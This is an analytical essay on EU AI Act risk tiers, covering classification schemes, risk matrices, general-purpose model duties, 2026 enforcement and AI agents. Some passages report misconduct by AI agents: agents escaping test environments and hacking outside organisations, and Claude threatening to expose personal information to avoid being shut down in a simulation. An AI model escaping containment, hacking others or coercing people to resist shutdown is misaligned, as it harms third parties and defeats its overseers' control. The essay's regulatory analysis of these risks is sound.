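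The tests also require an independent standard for what counts as a wrong decision. Before October 2019, an auditor who re-examined the Dutch repayment demands under the courts' reading of the law would have found many of the harshest ones correct, so the appeals procedure would have seemed to have few errors to fix.

A lower risk rating is easiest to justify when people can opt out in a competitive market, as with the clothes service, because they don't have to prove that anyone made a mistake. On present evidence, appeals and overrides would rarely justify lowering the rating by much. The case would be stronger than most for a procedure that suspends the harm until the dispute is settled, as the Polish insurance check does.

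## Do different schemes put the same system in the same tier?

European schemes largely agree about systems that do very little harm, such as clothes recommenders, and about systems that can ruin people who have no way to avoid them, such as welfare fraud scores. They differ more about the systems in between, most sharply about social media feeds. Krafft and colleagues put these feeds in the same class as recruitment software, while the AI Act leaves them out of its high-risk tier.

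The table compares the German pyramid, the matrix by Krafft and colleagues, and the Act. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's criteria. The other placements come from the schemes' own examples or, for the Act, from Annex III.

| System | German pyramid (levels 1 to 5) | Matrix by Krafft and colleagues (classes 0 to 4) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes recommender | 1* | 0 | No special tier* |
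| CV ranking | 3* | 2 | High-risk |
| Consumer credit score | 4* | 2* for a car loan, 3* for a mortgage | High-risk |
| Welfare fraud score | 4* | 3* | High-risk* |
| Social media feed | 3* or 4* | 2 | Not high-risk* |

The whole pyramid column is inferred, because the Data Ethics Commission summarised its criteria without worked examples. Even the bottom level is open to dispute. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020) that the commission saw potential for harm even in a drinks machine.

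The matrix numbers its classes from zero, so they nearly match the pyramid's levels after one is subtracted from each level. The Act is coarser and puts both systems in the same tier in four of the ten possible pairs among the five systems. CV ranking falls in the middle of both German schemes but in the Act's strictest tier short of a ban.

### Why the feed divides the schemes

Krafft and colleagues put feeds in class 2 because feeds can damage public debate. In the 2019 version of the matrix, Krafft and Zweig also put Facebook's news feed in class 2, but put Google's search engine in class 1.

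How Krafft and Zweig classify a system depends partly on whether outsiders can inspect it. In 2017, more than 4,000 people donated their search results to a study, which found that Google hardly personalised them. As long as such checks keep giving this result, Krafft and Zweig consider the danger of "filter bubbles" fairly low. Facebook's feed is almost impossible to check this way, for technical and privacy reasons, and they argue that assessors who lack information should assume the worst. A company could therefore move its system to a lower class by letting outsiders examine it.

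A system's rating can also depend on its audience. An adult can reject the next video that YouTube's autoplay suggests, but a toddler cannot. Krafft and Zweig rate the possible harm to toddlers much higher, although the software and the data are the same.

Under the Act, a feed is high-risk only if Annex III lists its purpose. The annex covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A feed is normally intended to show people posts that interest them, even if it also affects an election. Parliament's 2023 position would have listed the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final Act does not list them.

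The EU regulates these feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services pose to public debate and elections, and must give users an opt-out in the form of a feed that does not rely on profiling. The AI Act's tier therefore understates how strictly EU law treats feeds.

The pyramid could put a dominant network's feed on level 4, because its criteria include market power and damage to society as a whole. That would place the feed above CV ranking, reversing the Act's order. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Position of the Digital Society on the Regulation of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), a Swiss proposal, also covers risks to both individuals and society.

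### One credit score, two classes

Krafft and colleagues describe the harm in class 2 as "unacceptable, although not existentially severe". Krafft and Zweig call the harm from a wrong credit score existential if it prevents a reliable borrower from building a home. Together, these statements suggest that a score that decides a mortgage belongs in class 3. The same score would fit class 2 if it decided an €8,000 car loan and the applicant could try other lenders.

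The Act puts both uses in the high-risk tier. This is simpler for a credit agency that sells one score to many banks, because it could hardly build its software to one standard for car loans and another for home loans. The pyramid may well put both uses on level 4, because one agency's score can affect a person's dealings with many companies.

### Does a right of appeal change the class?

The fraud score seems to belong in class 3, because a welfare claimant has no other agency to turn to and losing a benefit can be devastating. But the 2019 version of the matrix also counted appeals. Krafft and Zweig give the example of income tax returns, which some German states check automatically. Taxpayers cannot choose another tax office, but they can object and have an official look again, which makes the lack of choice less serious. By the same reasoning, a welfare score with a good appeals procedure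 might belong in class 2. The later version leaves out appeals, so the score stays in class 3.

Other placements changed between the versions. Election advertising was the example for class 3 in 2019, partly because German law already gives political parties equal access to airtime. In the later article, targeted political advertising is a candidate for a ban. Krafft and Zweig acknowledge that a placement can depend on the assessor's standpoint. The Chinese government, for instance, would see far less harm in its planned citizen score than a democracy would. They propose workshops in which the main stakeholders discuss a system until they largely agree where it belongs.

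The welfare score's tier under the Act is less certain than the credit score's. Annex III covers software that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A provider might argue that a score that only selects files for inspection does none of this, but that argument is weak if officials suspend payments because of a high score. The score also profiles claimants, which rules out the Article 6(3) exemption. It could count as banned social scoring if data from unrelated parts of claimants' lives led to worse treatment.

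### How many real systems are high-risk?

Experts can disagree even when they apply the same scheme. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) started with 760 descriptions of AI projects from a public German database. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar independently classified them under the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, in batches of 50, then discussed their differences. They removed duplicates and vague descriptions along the way, settled 514 cases and failed to settle 21.

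Of the 514 systems, 160 (31%) were high-risk, 39 (8%) had only transparency duties, 315 (61%) were low-risk, and none was banned. The three experts agreed at once on 60.5% of these cases, compared with about 26% if they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions (0.31³ + 0.08³ + 0.61³ ≈ 0.26). They had to discuss the rest, so some of the disagreement between schemes may come from the people applying them.

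Many of the unsettled cases depended on what counts as a safety component. One was software that predicts when machines need maintenance. If it fails, ordinary quality checks may catch the problem, so the software may not be a safety component. But companies might drop those checks as they come to trust the software, which would then become a safety component without any change to its code.

appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) found a lower share of high-risk systems but much more uncertainty. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems from ten business functions, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. It used the Commission's draft and the amendments then under discussion. It rated 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and 42 (40%) as unclear, and thought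 one might be banned. The true high-risk share in this sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had estimated 5% to 15% for AI systems in general.

Both results depend heavily on which systems were in the sample, so neither study shows that the Commission was wrong. Nine of appliedAI's ten human resources systems were high-risk. Without the human resources systems, the share of clear high-risk cases falls to 10 out of 96, or about 10%. In the study by Hauer and colleagues, 98 of the 160 high-risk systems were medical devices. Without them, the share falls to 62 out of 416, or 15%. Only 25 of the 514 systems, about 5%, were high-risk because of Annex III, which covers most of the decisions about people discussed so far. But companies and researchers had volunteered the entries, and the database did not cover government systems systematically, so welfare scores were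 probably underrepresented.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the final Article 6(3) exemption, the 2026 amendment and the Commission's draft guidelines. Some of the doubtful cases would be easier to classify today. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether a company that must detect money laundering acts on behalf of the police, but the draft guidelines have since clarified this.

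### When a matrix ranks risks wrongly

A matrix can also misplace systems even when everyone agrees on the facts. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of grids that combine a harm's frequency and severity. Suppose a grid scores both from 0 to 1 and splits each at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above it, and "medium" otherwise.

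| Risk | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 | Medium |
| B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| D | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

Risk A is almost twice as large as risk B but gets the lower rating, because its probability is just under the category boundary. The grid also gives B the same rating as a catastrophe that is certain to happen (a value of 1 on both axes), although that risk is nearly four times as large as B. Cox found that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix that ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

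Matrices perform worst when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. Cox calls them "worse than useless" for some risks of this kind. For example, probability and severity add up to 0.75 in both C and D. Among all risks with that total, every risk rated "low" is larger than every risk rated "medium", so someone who always dealt with the higher-rated risk first would do worse than someone who chose by tossing a coin.

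Matrices work better when the two values rise together, as Cox accepts in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, a business software and information company. Most of the examples that Krafft and colleagues use fit this pattern, but a single axis would rank those systems in much the same order. Systems that are harmful but easy to leave, or harmless but unavoidable, most need a second axis, and the matrix is least reliable for them.

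Cox's criticism applies only partly to harm and dependence. He could show that a matrix ranked two hazards wrongly because he had an independent measure of risk, frequency multiplied by severity. Nobody has such a measure for a lost job combined with a missing appeals procedure, and the AI Ethics Impact Group rejects multiplication even for ordinary risks. A system that lands in a surprising tier is therefore not necessarily in the wrong one. Cox's finding that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings is harder to dismiss, because assessors have to judge both harm and dependence without an agreed scale.

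### Are the cells only a guide?

Krafft and colleagues set no hard thresholds between their classes and expect regulators to assess each case. They consider rigid boundaries inappropriate because how much risk to accept depends on social values.

This is a good reply if regulators use the matrix to decide which systems to inspect first. If they place a dangerous system too low, they can move it up when complaints arrive, and placing a harmless system too high only wastes an inspection.

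The reply is much weaker once the cell determines legal duties. Suppose a bank's credit software is on the border between classes 2 and 3. In class 3, the bank might have to use an interpretable model instead of a neural network. It needs to know this before it builds the software, and it has no halfway option. Whoever decides which class applies creates a hard threshold, even if the matrix has none. If regulators decide case by case, similar banks may get different answers. If the bank decides for itself, as providers do under the Act, it has a strong reason to score its software just below the threshold, at 0.49 rather than 0.51.

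Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing their reasons, so that later decisions follow earlier ones. Smaller steps between classes would also help. In the 2019 matrix, each class keeps the duties of the classes below it and adds a few, so a system placed one class too low escapes only the added duties. The Act's list of uses leaves less room for argument than a matrix does, but a system that wrongly escapes the high-risk tier escapes nearly all the duties discussed so far.

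### Assessing scenarios

Some researchers would rather assess what could happen in a particular situation than give a system one rating. In a white paper, Heesen and colleagues consider the EU's risk levels necessary but not sufficient, according to acatech. They want regulators to take account of the specific context as well, and call for complaint bodies and clear liability rules.

Novelli and colleagues propose a method for assessing scenarios under the Act. They draw on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which treats risk as the result of a hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and the responses to it. For example, the same flood does more damage in a crowded valley without defences than in an empty one. Novelli and colleagues add a proportionality test, which weighs conflicting values, such as preventing fraud and protecting claimants from discrimination.

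For the welfare fraud score, the hazard might be an outdated income record that makes honest claimants look suspicious. Exposure would be the number of claimants with such records, and vulnerability would depend on how long they could manage without the benefit. The same software, with the same error rate, is far more dangerous if the agency responds to a high score by stopping payments at once and hearing the claimant three months later than if it sends a letter asking for documents while payments continue.

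This gives contestability a clear role, because assessors can check whether a particular appeal would come in time to prevent a particular harm. It also avoids averaging the two scenarios into a "medium" risk. But assessors can leave out an inconvenient scenario, and weighing fraud prevention against discrimination requires judgements as open to dispute as those behind a matrix. The provider would also struggle to use the method to choose a tier before sale, because it may not know how each agency will respond to a high score.

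The method seems more useful for deciding what to do once the tier is known. Novelli and colleagues suggest using it to implement the Act, to judge how significant a risk is, and to help deployers build their own risk management systems. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly offers a framework for proportionate controls and the harm that remains after them. A welfare agency could use such an assessment to decide that a high score must never stop a payment before a caseworker has heard the claimant. The scoring system would remain high-risk under the Act, but an outdated income record would be much less likely to leave someone without money for rent.

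## Do the tiers fit general-purpose AI?

The AI Act's tiers depend on a system's purpose, but a general-purpose AI model has no specific purpose. The same model can draft a letter, debug a program, summarise a medical file or rank job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, these rules entered the Act later, after generative AI had spread rapidly.

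The solution was a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model is the trained component, while a system is the product built around it, such as an assistant with a chat window and access to a company's files. A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

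### Which models pose a systemic risk?

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties of these providers. They must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt only from the first two.

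Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that come specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on them. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in the European Commission's *Recital 110* include major accidents, help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, disinformation, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

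According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. But under recital 111, the total also includes computation used to generate synthetic data and fine-tune the model. If these took another 2 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply.

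A provider can estimate the computation needed for training before it begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But computation is a proxy for capability, and better algorithms allow developers to build equally capable models with less computation. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, though the July 2026 text still has the original figure.

Designation can cover capable models below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* gives the criteria:

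- the number of parameters, the training data and the computation
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

Unlike the criteria for changing Annex III, none of these criteria covers whether people can avoid the model or correct what it does. The provider, however, can contest the classification. It may rebut the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission has designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment.

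Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

### How does the Code of Practice grade a risk?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out the details. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way for providers to show compliance. Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, because only a harmonised standard can do that, and the Commission had not requested one for these models by October 2026.

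The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider first identifies the risks. It always considers four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others specific to its model. It then works out how each harm might come about, tests the model and estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm.

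Next, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to specify acceptance criteria and use them to decide whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. These criteria are generally risk tiers in the provider's own safety policy. A template by the evaluation organisation METR (2025) has sections on deciding which risks to accept and on when future models might reach higher tiers.

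For example, a provider might place a model in a lower tier for cyberattacks if it can help an amateur adapt known malicious software, and in a higher tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in a power grid without human help. The provider might release the lower-tier model with ordinary safeguards, but keep the higher-tier model from the public until it can show that the model's safeguards work.

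These tiers differ a good deal from the Act's. Each set covers only one kind of risk, and each provider draws its own lines, which may differ from another company's. This flexibility is useful because capabilities change faster than legislation. But a provider under pressure to release a model has a reason to start the higher tier just above what the model can do.

The Code's main safeguard against this is outside testing. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent evaluators must test the model unless the provider either can show that it is "similarly safe" to a model that already complies or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code also requires the oversight, ownership, monitoring and independent checking of risk to be separated within the company, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*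 (2026) interprets this requirement.

Severity also affects how quickly a provider must report an incident. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a cybersecurity breach.

### What has changed since August 2026?

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order providers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before giving such an order, it normally holds talks in which the provider can offer binding commitments.

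The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55.

Euronews reported that the AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). AI agents from both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the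 replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

Any proceedings may depend on the Act's exclusion for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers who doubt the Act covers these incidents point out that they happened during testing. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. If the exclusion prevails over Article 55, a company could test a dangerous model with few duties under the Act until it puts the model on the market, even if the tests have already harmed outsiders. Otherwise, the Commission will have to say when an experiment becomes regulated development.

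The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk reports that three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify computation figures and safety test results.

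### What happens to severity and contestability?

Severity remains central to the rules for models, but these rules concern harm on the scale of a society. The three parts of the UN test still apply. A biological weapon could do grave harm, a model with millions of users has a wide scope, and a harmful model may be impossible to take back once its developer has let people download it, because a recall does not delete existing copies.

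Contestability matters much less. Suppose criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel a patient's operation. The patient never used the model, so she could not have opted out of it. Nobody made a decision about her that she could ask the model's provider to review, and no hospital employee had a chance to override the output the criminals relied on.

A matrix with a dependence axis would presumably give her the highest rating. But it would give the same rating to almost everyone at risk from such an attack, whichever model the criminals used. A regulator cannot use an axis to sort models if nearly every case has the same value on it, so leaving it out loses little here.

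Discrimination is different. Suppose a model scores foreign degrees too low and 500 employers use recruitment tools built on it. Each rejected applicant has a decision to contest, and the combined harm may be large enough to count as systemic. But an applicant who wins an appeal changes only one employer's decision, and the model still scores other people's foreign degrees too low. She probably cannot see the pattern either, because it only becomes clear when someone compares many employers' decisions.

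Affected people have one indirect way to reach the model's provider. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, they can complain to the AI Office under Article 85, and companies that build on a model have their own channel for complaints about its documentation, copyright policy or security. There is also a tool for whistleblowers.

The closest equivalent to an override is the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model. That power could protect far more people than a recruiter can by correcting one ranking, but only if the Commission learns of the danger in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post.

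### When is a general assistant high-risk?

A company that sells an assistant built on its own model may have duties under both the rules for models and the rules for systems. Selling the assistant normally counts as putting the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The assistant is also an AI system, so its tier depends on its intended purpose, which is hard to establish for a product meant to help with any task.

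Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly usable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that presents a system this way and does not mention recruitment has therefore probably included recruitment in its intended purpose. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts and advertising.

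This seems to blur the Act's distinction between a system's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to decide what the purpose is. The paragraph can be reconciled with the Act if the provider's exclusions are considered first. Ranking applicants with an assistant is then misuse if the provider has properly ruled it out, and otherwise one of the many uses for which the provider offers the assistant.

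Without a rule like paragraph 12, the provider with the vaguest marketing would have the lightest duties. But the rule is demanding for an honest provider, because an assistant that can do almost anything can also grade exams, assess borrowers and evaluate asylum claims. Its provider could hardly test it properly for every use in Annex III, so the easiest response is to exclude all of those uses.

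The law firm Wilson Sonsini reacted in much this way in a briefing published before the consultation closed on 23 June 2026. The firm concludes from the examples in the draft that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly. It advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. Providers can follow this advice without changing their software.

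### An employer becomes a provider

Suppose a haulage company in 2028 pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose AI assistant and asks it to rank the applicants for a depot manager's job. The company's duties depend largely on how the seller has presented the assistant.

| How the seller presents the assistant | High-risk when sold? | Provider of the system used for ranking | Must the seller help with compliance? |
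|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any task at work, with no limits | Yes | The seller | Yes, as provider |
| The terms forbid recruitment, but an advertisement shows a recruiter making a shortlist | Yes | The seller | Yes, as provider |
| All materials clearly exclude recruitment and other high-risk uses | No | Probably the employer | Generally not |

The last row follows from the European Commission's *Article 25*. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the last case, the original seller is no longer the provider of that system.

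The seller would normally have to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25 has stated explicitly that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the seller clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion can therefore both keep the seller out of the high-risk tier and free it from helping the employer.

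Under Article 25, the haulage company would take on a provider's high-risk duties, which it could hardly carry out for software it cannot inspect. In practice, this means the company should stop using the software for recruitment and buy a proper recruitment tool, which is reasonable. The rule protects applicants much less if the company has never heard of it and carries on.

It is also unclear when an employer has changed a system's purpose. Building the assistant into its recruitment software would surely count, but a recruiter who pastes in a few CVs may not think she has modified anything. Another provision requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the systems and models it uses, but the Act does not explain how this fits with the seller's freedom not to help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

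Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an employer that fine-tuned the underlying model on past hiring decisions would rarely become a provider of the model as well. But fine-tuning would give the employer more control over the rankings and make it harder to argue that it was merely using an office tool.

On paper, a rejected applicant has similar rights to notice and an explanation in all three cases. But in the third, an employer that does not realise it is using a high-risk system is unlikely to tell her anything. The rules for models may not help her either, because discrimination is not among the four risks that the Code always requires providers to consider. The model's provider could test thoroughly for cyberattacks and biological weapons without anyone checking whether the assistant ranks women lower than men.

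### Should duties follow models or uses?

Throughout the negotiations of 2022 and 2023, lawmakers disagreed about whether the tiers fit general-purpose AI. The Council's draft of December 2022 tried to extend the existing tiers by applying adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might put to high-risk uses, unless the provider had excluded all such uses in good faith. Lawmakers later dropped that approach, but paragraph 12 is close to it.

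Parliament's draft of June 2023 instead put duties on the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how their customers used them. The argument was that a fault in a model can spread to every product built on it, and that the companies building those products often cannot see or repair it. For example, the 500 employers whose tools undervalue foreign degrees could each test their own tool, but they would be looking separately for a fault that only the model's developer could fix at the source.

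In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued for regulating the uses of AI and leaving the models themselves to codes of conduct. They thought the risk lay in how people applied a model, and they worried about burdening European developers. Their argument was reasonable for many algorithmic decision systems, since a ranking is much less dangerous when a recruiter reads every CV. But a list of uses cannot cover a harmful use that no provider would advertise. It also does not cover the agents that hacked outside organisations during testing, before any customer had used them.

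The final Act regulates both general-purpose models and their uses. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that some models face stricter rules because they could do significant harm if not closely regulated. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that a model developer is best placed to test for dangerous capabilities, while an employer who uses the model to rank people knows what the ranking will decide. Each therefore has duties it can plausibly carry out.

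This division of labour works poorly when a model's fault causes harm only in a particular use, as with the foreign degrees. The developer may not test for the fault, and the employer may not be able to explain it. One remedy would be to make developers test widely used models for bias in common high-risk uses and share the results with the companies that build on them. Developers already have to give these companies technical information, so the change would fit the existing rules. Testing would cost developers more than a list of exclusions, but employers would know what to look for before rejecting anyone.

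## Do the tiers fit AI agents?

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human direction, often using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The AI Act has no separate tier for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, although the Commission calls its thinking preliminary. An agent's tier therefore depends mainly on its intended purpose, as it does for any other system.

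Suppose that in 2028 a café owner asks an agent to get her second café ready to open by June. She gives it access to her email, her calendar and a company bank card. Over several weeks, it books a plumber, pays deposits, compares ovens and answers messages.

### What does an agent change?

A recruitment filter makes one kind of decision about each applicant, whereas the café owner's agent takes hundreds of small steps. Harm can come from a combination of steps that each look harmless. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked, and the machine lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street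 Journal's offices it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved since then, but a loss that builds up this way is still hard to contest because there is no single decision to appeal against.

The owner sets the overall goal, but the agent works out the smaller goals itself. If a plumber cancels, for example, the agent looks for another without being asked. It can also use methods that nobody would have approved. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a simulated company in which Claude, after learning from emails that managers planned to shut it down, threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds.

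An agent can also harm people who have never dealt with its user. Suppose the café owner's agent mistakes a self-employed repairer's website for a scam and posts a public warning about him. He has no contract with the owner and no customer service to call. She could delete the post, but people would already have read it. A bank can withdraw a wrongful refusal, but an agent may have sent the money or the message before anyone checks.

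### When are linked parts one system?

Agents often consist of several components, and a provider could try to classify each one separately. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems prevents this. Components count as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, as with a CV converter and a ranking tool sold together. The Commission extends this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

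For example, a recruitment agent might have one component that extracts facts from CVs, one that compares them with the job description and one that writes the invitations. Without paragraph 75, the provider could argue that the first performs a procedural task, the second only prepares a decision and the third only carries it out, even though together they choose whom to interview.

Paragraph 76 limits the rule by letting a strictly procedural or preparatory function stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A component that books interview rooms would stay exempt because it works the same way for any meeting, but the component that extracts facts from CVs would not, because the comparison depends on those facts.

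The line is harder to draw when one general-purpose model plans the steps, reads the documents and writes the messages, because the "components" may be little more than different instructions to the same model. The model's reading of a CV is hard to separate from its judgement of the applicant, although a calendar can still be separated easily from such an agent.

Paragraph 75 also assumes that someone configured the parts to work together. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, focuses on agents that interact across the boundaries of providers or organisations. For example, a jobseeker's agent might negotiate hours and pay with an employer's agent. No provider combined the two, so it is unclear whose intended purpose the combination serves. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, find a similar gap in the Code of Practice for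 general-purpose models, which acknowledges risks that emerge only when agents interact but gives no guidance on reducing them.

### A task nobody assigned

While the café owner's agent is arranging the opening, 60 people hear about the new café and write to ask for work. The owner has never mentioned hiring. The agent scores the enquiries, invites six people to meet the owner and politely turns down the other 54.

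Ranking applicants is on the Annex III list, and under paragraph 75 the scoring and the messages count together. The payments to the plumber presumably remain outside. But paragraph 75 covers linked actions only if they serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. Under paragraphs 77 and 78, the provider determines this purpose before selling the agent, so the agent's later actions cannot change it.

The tier therefore depends on how the provider presented the agent. If the provider offered it for any office task, without limits, recruitment was probably part of its purpose under paragraph 12 of the draft, and the agent was high-risk from the start. If the provider properly excluded recruitment, the agent was not high-risk when sold. The café owner would take on the provider's duties if she changed the purpose, but it is hard to argue that she did, since she may not know that the agent has rejected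 anyone.

In that case, the 54 people would probably have no right to notice or an explanation under the AI Act, although the agent rejected them just as a high-risk recruitment tool would. The GDPR protects them better, because Article 22 depends on how automated a decision is, and nobody checked these rejections. They could ask for a human review if they knew that software had rejected them.

A babysitter ranked by a parent's AI agent might have neither protection. The parent is probably not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The GDPR has a similar exception for purely personal activities.

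One remedy would be to require a provider whose contract excludes recruitment to make the agent stop and ask the user before it starts a recruitment task. The exclusion would then be built into the software as well as written in the contract, and the provider could test it before sale. This would not be easy to build, since replying to people who ask about jobs looks much like any other correspondence. But it would at least give the café owner a chance to notice that she was about to use the agent to rank job applicants.

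### How much can a person check?

The Act relies on human oversight to catch the errors of high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues think this approach is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without human involvement, and simple arithmetic supports their view.

Suppose each of an agent's actions has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that 200 actions contain at least one error is:

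1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that gets 99.5% of its actions right will therefore make a mistake in 63% of such tasks. To lower that to 5%, it could make only about one error per 3,900 actions.

If the café owner spent 30 seconds checking each of the 200 actions, she would need 100 minutes. She might do some of the work faster herself. She would also need a lot of patience, because there would be an average of one error among the 200 actions. Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1% of their software's recommendations, even though they met each unemployed person face to face.

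In practice, errors are not independent. If the agent misreads the opening date, it may get 30 bookings wrong at once. At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer tasks, with more mistakes in each affected task.

The calculation also works only if people can recognise an error. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities when allocating scarce housing assistance. Often no single allocation is clearly correct, so a figure such as 0.5% would have little meaning. For the same reason, they think the Act's requirements of accuracy and consistency fit agents badly.

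### Approving only what cannot be undone

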